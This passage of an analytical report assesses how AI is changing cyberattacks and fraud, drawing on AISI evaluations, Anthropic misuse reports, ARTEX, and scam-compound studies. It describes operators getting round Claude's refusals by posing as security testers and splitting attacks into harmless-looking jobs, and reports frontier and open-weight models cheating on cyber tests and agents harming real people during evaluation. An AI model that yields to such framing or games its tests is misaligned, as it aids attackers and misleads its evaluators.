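Zero Energy had automated controls, but no security team to notice an intruder and throw them out. AISI also didn't penalise models for setting off alarms on its earlier ranges, so it can't say whether they would stay hidden on a real network. An attack that sets off alarms might succeed on these ranges but fail within minutes where a security team is watching. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that an automated defender, which closed off routes during the attack, cut AI attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, depending on the network.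 The company sells such defences, and the range is too wide to show much more than that active defence can make attacks less likely to succeed.

Detection also changes the arithmetic, since a failed attack may cost the attacker servers, stolen accounts and the chance to try that victim again. Then there is the matter of getting paid. A thief who controls a network still has to find something worth stealing or locking, frighten the owner into paying, and launder the proceeds. Suppose that:

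- an attempt costs $168 in computing
- one attempt in four succeeds against a live security team
- each failure costs the attacker another $2,000
- one victim in five pays

A successful break-in then costs the thief ($168 + 0.75 × $2,000) ÷ 0.25, or $6,672, and each victim who pays costs five times that, about $33,400. Computing accounts for only $3,360 of the $33,400, so even free computing would save the thief only a tenth. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a further fall in the price of AI might make little difference to such a thief. A model that was better at avoiding detection would save much more.

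A spy who only wants to read a ministry's email doesn't need a ransom and so avoids the last of these costs. But the spy can't switch to an easier victim, and being noticed may ruin the operation.

Some flaws in the tests make the models look more capable than they are. Because of a configuration mistake, the models on Zero Energy began with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly as if someone had already broken in for them, though they still had no passwords. AISI plans to test attacks that start from outside and from inside separately. Cheating is another problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models AISI checked for cheating did so on cyber tasks. A real attacker is free to cheat too, but a shortcut that exists only because of the test's design is no use against a company.

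Other differences between the tests and real attacks may make the models look weaker than they are. The models had no internet access on Zero Energy, whereas an attacker could look things up and download tools. AISI allowed internet access in some tests until agents used it to take action against real people, an incident that AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) discusses. Models also did better on The Last Ones when they had more tokens, and were still improving at the token limit. AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. The network's small size could have made the task harder or easier, because having no cloud systems and no staff to deceive meant fewer ways in but also less to search.

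Finally, AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models. An ordinary customer would have to get round them, so $168 is the price for somebody who already has an unrestricted model. Most criminals can't get an unrestricted copy of GPT-6.2 Astra, but they can download an open-weight model.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them with earlier closed models. On short, separate tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

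The longer estimate is probably more relevant to sophisticated attacks, which depend on linking many steps, though AISI gives it less weight because it has only a few cyber ranges and many more short tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses an index combining several cyber tests, also gives a figure near the top of AISI's range of estimates for the newer GLM-5.3. Open-weight models seem to lag a little more at hacking than in general ability, where Barry's colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of only four months.

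Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview five months earlier, had a strong ability to build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed, so it has an interest in presenting open ones as dangerous. But the Firefox exploits, which came from an outside group, support Anthropic's view of what the model can do. The exact size of the gap is more doubtful, since Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that this model also broke the rules in some of its tests.

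Open-weight models are cheaper to run, but the price of an attempt can be misleading. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 with Opus 4.5. But DeepSeek's model got less far than the others, so its low price per attempt doesn't show that a takeover would be cheap. The fairest comparison uses short tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, because there the cost of an attempt is also the cost of a success. On those tasks DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. An attacker could therefore use a very cheap model for the easy stages and an expensive one, or a person, for the hard stages.

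The lag gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models before everyone has a model of the same quality. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so if the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027. This estimate extrapolates from a short record, and AISI warned in the summer that open-weight developers might take longer to match the latest jumps than they had taken with earlier ones. Attackers don't need to wait for such a model to target a small, poorly defended company, because GLM-5.3 is already close to what Mythos Preview could do in April.

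## How have attackers used AI, and how much damage has followed?

Attackers used AI in many break-ins in 2025 and 2026 and stole government records, customer databases and the mailboxes of drone manufacturers. It is much less clear whether AI has increased the total damage from cyberattacks. Most successful attacks still rely on old methods, and nobody records how many of the AI-assisted ones would have failed without AI.

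### The spying campaign of September 2025

The best-known case is a campaign that Anthropic detected among users of its model Claude in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins, which would be about one target in six if a handful means five.

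The operators chose the targets. Several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then searched the networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. During this work, the operators mainly approved the riskier steps, such as moving from searching to attacking. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

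Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got round this by posing as employees of security firms testing a client's defences, and by splitting the attack into small jobs that looked harmless individually. This worked until the persistence of the activity led to their detection.

Journalists have widely repeated Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but it is unclear what the percentage measures. Humans accounted for only 3 or 4% of the time in the sequence above, so Anthropic must have counted something else as well, perhaps the effort of setting up each operation. The percentage also doesn't measure how much AI added to the group's capabilities. The group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools, and a state with enough trained staff might have broken into the same organisations by hand, though more slowly.

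Claude's results were also unreliable. They included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check them. Anthropic published no technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so outside researchers couldn't verify its account.

### What a company can learn from its own users

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE.

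Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 560, or 67%, used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move from computer to computer inside a victim's network, the stage where models have improved so much in AISI's simulated networks. The study ended a month before AISI reported its first complete takeover, so the 6.5% share may well be higher now.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They think this is mainly because attackers are moving towards more dangerous uses, but accept that better detection may have contributed.

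Better detection could explain the whole rise in the riskier accounts' share. If attackers' behaviour stayed the same but Anthropic became two and a half times as good at catching the riskier accounts, and no better at catching the rest, it would catch about 84 riskier accounts for every 66.5 low-risk ones, instead of 33.5. The riskier share would then rise from 33.5% to 56%. An improvement of that size is plausible because Anthropic was building up its investigations team. The mix of common techniques also barely changed over the year, which is another reason to be cautious about concluding that attackers changed their behaviour. The researchers chose these accounts from a larger number of banned ones because they had enough detail about them, and well-documented attackers may not be typical.

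More surprisingly, technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation. The spies of September 2025 got the maximum score of 100, although they used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users. They stood out because they had built software around Claude that let it carry out one stage after another without waiting for instructions.

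By September 2026 Anthropic had found other people working in the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including these four:

| Attacker | Targets | Confirmed results |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components; over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
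| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion gang | Software companies, an airline, an energy company and others | Over a terabyte of data from one technology provider; data on about 200 customers of another company |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two university students | About 50 organisations | Student data from an education company; citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency |
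| French-speaking political activist, apparently alone | European parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records, some showing people's political opinions |

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The activist's case is the best evidence for this, since one person kept up a campaign against many organisations for a month. The other cases are weaker evidence, because ShinyHunters was stealing data on a huge scale before it had AI agents, and Russian intelligence has always had plenty of skilled hackers. For them AI probably saved time. The Russian group, for example, had agents check whether security products could detect its malicious software and rebuild any that was detectable.

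Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such attacks are. A developer can see what a user asked for and what the model did, often in more detail than the victim could reconstruct, but it can't see attackers who use another company's model or run an open-weight one themselves. If Anthropic's safeguards improve and fewer attackers use Claude, some may have switched to other models. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence and benefits from appearing vigilant, although publishing how criminals used its own product also reflects badly on it.

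### The water utility in Monterrey

The case that came closest to physical damage was an intrusion in January 2026 at the public water company of Monterrey, Mexico. The company serves roughly five million people, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026). A utility like this handles email and bills on an office network, where an intruder can steal customers' data. A separate industrial network controls the pumps and valves, and an intruder there might be able to interrupt the water supply.

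SecurityWeek reports that the unidentified attackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. The security firm Gambit discovered the campaign and brought in Dragos, a specialist in industrial systems, to examine the intrusion at the water company. Dragos found that the attackers were already in the office network when Claude identified one server as a gateway to the industrial side, although nobody had given it any information about industrial equipment. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried unsuccessfully to guess the password.

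The attack failed, but it still matters because Claude supplied knowledge that the attackers may have lacked, since few criminals know what an industrial gateway looks like. It was not a near miss for five million people, though, because even after getting through the gateway, the attackers would have had to understand the plant well enough to do damage, and to do it before the staff noticed and took over by hand. Gambit also found that the attackers had broken into several of the campaign's other victims with manual methods.

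### Attack software that anyone can download

The group behind the 2025 spying campaign had to build its own software to direct Claude, but a year later attackers could download a similar program for free. ARTEX, which a Chinese security engineer released in the summer of 2026, connects almost any language model to a set of hacking tools and directs the model through an attack. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that both criminals and states use it, and that some attackers gained high-level access to a network in under three hours. The engineer denied responsibility for any crimes and withdrew the program in October, but copies still circulate.

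The FBI alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), links ARTEX to the theft of about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Some may belong to companies testing their own defences, and many others are probably hidden, so the number of attackers could be higher or lower than 1,600.

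The European Commission was a more prominent victim. It detected an attack on 22 October 2026, the first in which the European Union has reported the use of an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). The Record's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* describes more than ten days of reported disruption to payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. Some of the disruption occurred because the Commission took services offline as a precaution. Investigators found no sign of broad theft of staff data, and the Commission knew of no ransom demand.

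British officials have seen many similar attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack, and none of the weaknesses exploited were new. The attacks were also easy to detect, at least for now, because programs like ARTEX try everything and generate a lot of conspicuous activity. The FBI puts more emphasis on novices, who it says can now run complex attacks on several targets at once. Both can be right, since a tool that only saves a professional time may let a beginner carry out an attack that would otherwise fail.

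### Has AI increased the total damage?

AI-assisted attacks can become more common without total attacks increasing, because criminals may use AI in attacks they would have carried out anyway. Suppose that criminals carry out 100 successful attacks in one year and 110 in the next, each costing the victim $1 million, and that 60 of those in the second year involve AI. It would be accurate to report that AI-assisted attacks cost $60 million, but total losses rose by only $10 million. If 50 of the AI-assisted attacks would have happened without AI, then AI added at most $10 million, since something else could have caused part of the increase.

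British figures show no increase in serious attacks up to the summer of 2026. According to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026), the NCSC received 1,831 reports in the year to 31 August. Of these, 337 needed the agency's help and 80 were nationally significant, down from 204 the year before. Luck or the way officials classified borderline cases may explain part of the decline, but it would be surprising if AI had greatly increased serious attacks in Britain while their number fell by more than half. But the year ended just before the NCSC noticed the marked rise, so the count doesn't show what has happened since.

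In 88% of incidents at large organisations, attackers still got in by one of four familiar routes, such as phishing or a flaw in a program connected to the internet. AI can assist with all four, so it may have played a part in some of these incidents.

Financial losses are even harder to interpret. The British government estimated in 2025 that malicious cyber activity costs the country's organisations £14.7 billion a year, about 0.5% of national income. The estimate predates 2026 and can't be used to measure losses that year. A single attack can also distort a year's total. Jaguar Land Rover, a carmaker, reported about £196 million in direct costs from an attack in 2025, but the Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body, estimated the cost to the whole economy at £1.9 billion, including losses at suppliers and dealers. That is 13% of the government's annual figure, and there is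 no public evidence that AI was involved. A smaller effect from AI could easily go unnoticed amid normal variation from year to year.

Worldwide forecasts are less reliable. Cybersecurity Ventures, a research firm, predicted in 2020 that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion a year by 2025. If every country lost the same share of its income as Britain, the total would be roughly $600 billion. The British estimate leaves out losses to individuals, but these could hardly explain a seventeenfold difference. Much of the gap probably comes from what each estimate includes, such as lost productivity or damaged reputations. The larger number is therefore a weak starting point for estimating how much AI adds to the damage.

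Sometimes investigators can't even establish that there was an attack. In mid-November 2026, within a few days of the FBI's alert about ARTEX, the United States had a Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to flights and problems at several large banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence of a connection, and companies had already traced several of the failures to technical faults.

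### What the intelligence agencies expect

Officials are more worried about the next two years than about the record so far. In a joint statement on 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). They predicted well how soon attackers would adopt AI, as the rise that the NCSC observed began about three months later. They did not forecast how much damage would follow.

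In its November 2026 annual review, the NCSC called it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of about 80 to 90%. The NCSC also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028.

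These statements are bold about use but cautious about harm. A single ransomware attack on one small water company would make the first prediction come true, even if nobody lost their water supply. The NCSC also thinks AI is more likely to increase the scale of existing tactics than to find new flaws, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026). But a week before the review came out, governments and companies were rushing to install updates after AI helped find two critical flaws in a programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites.

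Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, gave a stronger warning in a speech in Doha on 5 December 2026. ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) reports that she told the world to prepare for "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption". She said MI6 was tracking potentially catastrophic risks from rogue actors who might use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or to attack infrastructure and the encryption that protects the global economy. Her statement is the closest of the official ones to the warning attributed to CSER.

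On the same day, the FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI. It describes a broad shift since at least October towards largely automated attacks, with ARTEX as one example.

Intelligence agencies know things that the public doesn't, and it would be foolish to ignore them when several agree. But they share much of their information, so a statement signed by five agencies is not five independent findings. They also have reason to warn too much rather than too little, because the public will forgive a spy chief much more readily for a false alarm than for failing to warn of a real disaster.

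### How bad could it get?

Two studies from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, estimate how bad the worst cases could be. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* covers programs that copy themselves between computers and destroy data. It models them on WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017. The White House put the damage from NotPetya alone at $10 billion.

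The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is what they call an elite exploit, which must work on widely used software, spread without anyone clicking anything, and give the attacker extensive control over each machine. Such exploits are so rare that both 2017 worms depended on one stolen from America's National Security Agency. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits would not qualify, because a victim has to open a web page first.

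The study breaks the risk down into how many people could make a worm, how many of them would want to, and how much damage each worm would do. If AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits, the researchers think the additional damage could plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. They also surveyed a small group of security experts and successful forecasters. When the group assumed this capability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

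These estimates are very uncertain, as the researchers acknowledge, because the survey was only a pilot and there have been few worms to learn from. But the approach shows why a year without a major worm is weak evidence of safety. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of a $20 billion worm from 2% to 6%. The expected loss rises from $400 million to $1.2 billion a year, but any given year still has a 94% chance of passing without such a worm. Loss statistics could look normal for a decade even though the risk had tripled.

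The other study, *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, estimates that causing $100 billion of damage by cutting off electricity would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, or about $140 of damage per person per day. The study puts this at about 10,000 times the scale of any cyberattack on a grid so far. A rough check supports that. In December 2015 hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours. A hundred million people without power for a week is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much.

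Even the attack on Poland's grid in December 2025, which Britain and the EU blame on Russia's security service, would have cut off at most 500,000 people if it had not failed.

AI could not make a blackout on this scale possible by supplying a single missing ingredient, as it could for the worm. Attackers would have to damage equipment that is hard to replace, or start a chain of failures and then stop engineers from restoring power. Either way, they would need to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. The researchers therefore doubt that AI companies should adopt costly precautions for this scenario alone. An AI system that let amateurs cause such a blackout would probably be even more dangerous in other ways, and the most powerful states may already be able to cause one but fear retaliation.

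However, AI agents have become better since 2025 at coordinating many tasks against many targets, so this bottleneck may ease faster than a shortage of rare knowledge would. The researchers consider a $10 billion attack on the grid much more feasible. If damage grows in proportion to the number of people affected and the length of the outage, such an attack would have to cut power to ten million people for a week, which is still far more than anyone has achieved.

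### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The likelihood of such attacks depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers more than it helps defenders. Both sides can use the same models, so more capable models do not automatically favour either.

The NCSC believes that "the structural advantage will remain with defenders", according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Because a company owns its network, it can install sensors wherever it likes, change anything that looks weak and decide what counts as normal behaviour, while an intruder has to work out how the network is set up. The company can also use AI to search its own computers for flaws before an attacker does. When the British government tried this in a project called DROMOS, it found hundreds of possible security problems, some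 of them critical. Once everybody has installed the fix for a flaw, that flaw is gone for good. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month in the autumn of 2026. If AI can find flaws faster than programmers create them, attackers should eventually run short of flaws to exploit.

The trouble is the condition that everybody installs the fix. A published fix also points attackers to the flaw, as it did for GLM-5.3 with Firefox, so AI shortens the time that owners have to install it. For each flaw,

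days of exposure = days until the fix is installed − days until an attacker has a working exploit

with zero as the minimum. The numbers below are invented.

| Time to install the fix | Exposure if an exploit takes 20 days | Exposure if an exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 days | 29 days |
| 15 days | 0 days | 14 days |
| 1 day | 0 days | 0 days |

In this example, a company that takes 15 days to install a fix used to be safe and now isn't, without having changed anything. It is also exposed more often, because AI leads software makers to publish more fixes. A company that installs every fix within a day gets only the benefits, so the same discovery of flaws can protect a well-run bank and put a badly run hospital in greater danger. This is presumably why the NCSC's latest advice, as summarised in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, is to patch within hours and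 connect fewer systems to the internet.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, explains why defenders can't simply automate the job. In a September 2026 article described in Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, he points out that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal because an exploit either works or doesn't. A defender's AI often gets no clear signal of success. A failed exploit also usually does the attacker little harm, while a faulty update can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Someone has to weigh that risk and answer for it, which takes time. In 2018, Bruce Schneier hoped that automation would relieve slow, bored defenders. It has done so for finding flaws, but much less for deciding what to do about them.

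Chismon expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, and the NCSC's confidence in defenders depends on investment that many organisations have yet to make. By early November 2026, some evidence supported both views. Software makers were publishing fixes at a record rate, and officials had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but added that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of them.

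Good practice is hardest to follow on old systems. Some run on software whose makers no longer issue fixes, so the owner can only isolate the system or replace it. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, cites auditors who blame the slow pace of replacement in the public sector on high costs, a lack of skills, cultural resistance and responsibilities split between too many bodies. Funders have tended to prefer projects with quick, predictable returns. AI can help rewrite old software, but only under supervision, and a mistake in a system that pays benefits or schedules operations could do as much harm as an attack.

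## How does AI change fraud?

Many thieves don't need to break into a computer, because they can persuade people to send them money. AI already handles much of the communication with victims in these scams, but far less of collecting the money and hiding where it went. Official figures can't show how much of the recent rise in losses is due to AI.

### Inside a scam compound

The most detailed evidence on how a large scam works comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which is based on interviews with 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of human trafficking. In romance baiting, a scammer befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment.

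Workers find victims by sending "wrong number" texts or by approaching people on dating sites. They ask about work, family and savings, and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. AI can write many variations of the opening message and research the targets, but in the compounds people still decide who is worth pursuing. The software tested in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* found accurate, useful information about 88% of its targets, although these volunteers had already told the researchers where and what they studied.

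Scammers then spend weeks in friendly conversation with the victim, mostly following a script. All 34 insiders interviewed since mid-2024 said their operation used ChatGPT every day to polish messages, translate them or draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% described attempts at fuller automation, such as one worker running several conversations at once with AI-written replies. None described software that handled this whole stage without a person.

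Once the victim trusts the scammer, managers hand the work to their best senior staff, because one mistake can waste weeks of preparation. These staff show the victim invented profits on a fake trading site, allow a small withdrawal, press for bigger deposits and make up fees when the victim tries to leave. People also run the laundering, which moves the money through a chain of accounts until it is hard to trace. Many launderers rely on "money mules", who let criminals use their bank accounts.

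In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on contacting victims and gaining their trust. AI could plausibly replace those roughly 260 people. Insiders said this hadn't happened because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. That may no longer be true, because the interviews ended in 2025 and AI of a given quality has become cheaper since.

### Can software win a stranger's trust?

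Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners. One was a person with six hours' training. The other was a program, built mainly on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that kept notes on earlier conversations, sometimes wrote first and paced its replies like a human. The volunteers believed both were people. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) did so for the program and four (18%) for the person.

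The two partners recommended different apps, so some volunteers may have just preferred one of the apps. The human partners also had far less practice than compound workers, and installing a free app is a much smaller risk than sending someone your savings. But the program kept up a convincing friendship for a week, and newer models are more capable. When the researchers later told the volunteers that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, though it may also mean that a specific warning would help.

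Two small studies add to the phishing experiments already described. *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, an earlier test, compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails that people designed using a set of persuasion rules. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) compared text messages written by GPT-4 with ones written by students under time pressure.

| Experiment | Participants | Human side | Response to AI | Response to humans |
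|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) | 112 | Rules for persuasion | 30–44% clicked | 69–79% clicked |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | Experts | 54% clicked | 54% clicked |
| Czybik and colleagues | About 7,700 | Emails tailored by hand | 10.0% clicked | 24.2% clicked |
| *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* | 25 | Students | 28% would click | 21% would click |
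| Gressel and colleagues | 22 | Briefly trained people | 46% installed an app | 18% installed an app |

AI did no better than careful human writers, and sometimes worse, but it did better than beginners. This suggests that AI helps people with little skill the most, although the two experiments with beginners were tiny and the difference in the text-message study could easily be due to chance.

### When a worse message makes more money

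As in the earlier phishing example, a scam message breaks even when its success rate equals its cost divided by the amount a victim pays. The phishing study by Heiding's group gives more realistic figures. The researchers assumed that a successful email earns $136 and that a criminal's time is worth $5.47 an hour, the average wage in Russia. An expert spends 30 minutes on each email, while the AI version takes one minute of human time and five cents in other costs. The least certain figure is the share of clicks that lead to a payment. The researchers used 2.35%, a figure from ordinary online marketing, because they had no credible figure for crime. The last row of the table shows the result if the AI emails are only a fifth as convincing.

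| Method | Cost per email | Needed to break even | Expected to pay | Profit from 10,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | $2.75 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 79 | −$10,100 |
| AI | $0.14 | 1 in 960 | 1 in 79 | $15,800 |
| AI, a fifth as convincing | $0.14 | 1 in 960 | 1 in 395 | $2,000 |

The AI emails make money and the expert's lose it, even though the expert's are much better. But the table leaves out the cost of building the software, which the researchers estimate at about $16,000, and the cost of collecting the money. If launderers kept half the takings, the profit in the last row would fall from $2,000 to about $300.

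Better filters would also reduce these profits. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 genuine ones. But 18 is too few to show that it rarely flags genuine mail. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of genuine emails, which nobody would tolerate, would still flag none of 18 about one time in 20.

Filters work less well when the message itself is innocent, such as a scammer asking how your day went. Gressel and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety filter, on invented conversations. It flagged 98% of the tax scams, which contained threats and demands, but only 2% of the romance-baiting chats, and those for the wrong reasons.

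### Cloned voices and faces

A voice-cloning system learns from recordings of many speakers to separate the words from the sound of the voice. Given a short sample of someone new, it can produce that person's voice saying anything, either from typed text or by converting a caller's speech live. For a live video deepfake, software tracks the fraudster's face and draws another person's face making the same movements, many times a second. Live fakes are harder to make than recorded ones because there is no time to correct errors, such as those that appear when a hand passes in front of the face.

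The best-known deepfake fraud probably didn't need software that works in real time. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling about $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

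In *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)*, Janus (2026) gives this case as an example of interactive, real-time deepfakes. But Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage. The figures on screen gave their orders and the call ended, so they never had to hold a real conversation. AI supplied the faces and voices, while people invented the story, kept pressuring the victim after the call and had the bank accounts ready.

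In February 2025, callers using what seemed to be a cloned voice of Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, asked some of the country's richest business people for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. Police traced the money to an account in the Netherlands and froze it.

A fake doesn't have to be good if the victim already trusts the sender. Janus also mentions a French woman who lost €830,000 to scammers posing as the actor Brad Pitt, a case that became public in January 2025. Their pictures of him in a hospital bed were so crude that strangers mocked her online.

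Janus thinks many deepfakes are now impossible to detect. Even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms, because fakes are rare among ordinary calls. Suppose one call in 10,000 is fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. In a million calls it would catch 95 fakes and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. Ringing the supposed caller back on a number you already have works however good the fake is, and would probably have saved Arup $25 million.

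### Stopping the payment

Banks can stop a scam without knowing whether AI was involved. British banks check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account. This often exposes a thief who pretends to be the customer's solicitor, but it does little against a fake investment firm, because the victim means to pay that account.

The losses follow this pattern. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, losses to scammers posing as a company's boss fell to £5.6 million in 2025, the lowest since 2021. Losses to fake police and bank staff fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020. But investment scams took a record £221.5 million, up 40%, and romance scams took a record £39.2 million. Victims of romance scams made nearly ten payments each on average, often starting with small ones that wouldn't look unusual to a bank.

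Losses in telephone banking fell by 53%, to £7.9 million. They should have risen if cloned voices were routinely fooling banks. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, attributes the fall partly to software that checks callers' voices and partly to fewer people banking by phone.

Since October 2024, British banks have also had to repay most victims of transfer scams. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the losses covered by the rules. This gives banks a strong reason to block suspicious payments, but thieves still keep any money that gets through. The rules don't cover international transfers or transfers between accounts at the same bank, and the consumer group Which? points to a sharp increase in scams using each type.

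### How much of the loss is due to AI?

Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). For the first time, the bureau also counted complaints that mentioned AI. It found 22,364, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
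| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fake emails from bosses or suppliers | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and false emergencies | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The true share is probably higher, because a victim who chatted for weeks with what seemed to be a person has no reason to mention AI. The FBI thinks many investment victims don't realise how far AI was involved. But some complaints may mention AI only because the scammer was selling a fake AI trading system. As with cyberattacks, AI may also have been involved in a loss without causing it.

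Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion. Even if all the recorded AI-related losses happened only because of AI, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase. AI use that victims didn't notice could account for more, but nobody has measured it.

beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes a Consumer Federation of America estimate that tries to account for crimes victims never report. It attributes $6.3 billion of the $148 billion total to AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the AI share is still about 4% and the estimate offers no separate evidence about AI.

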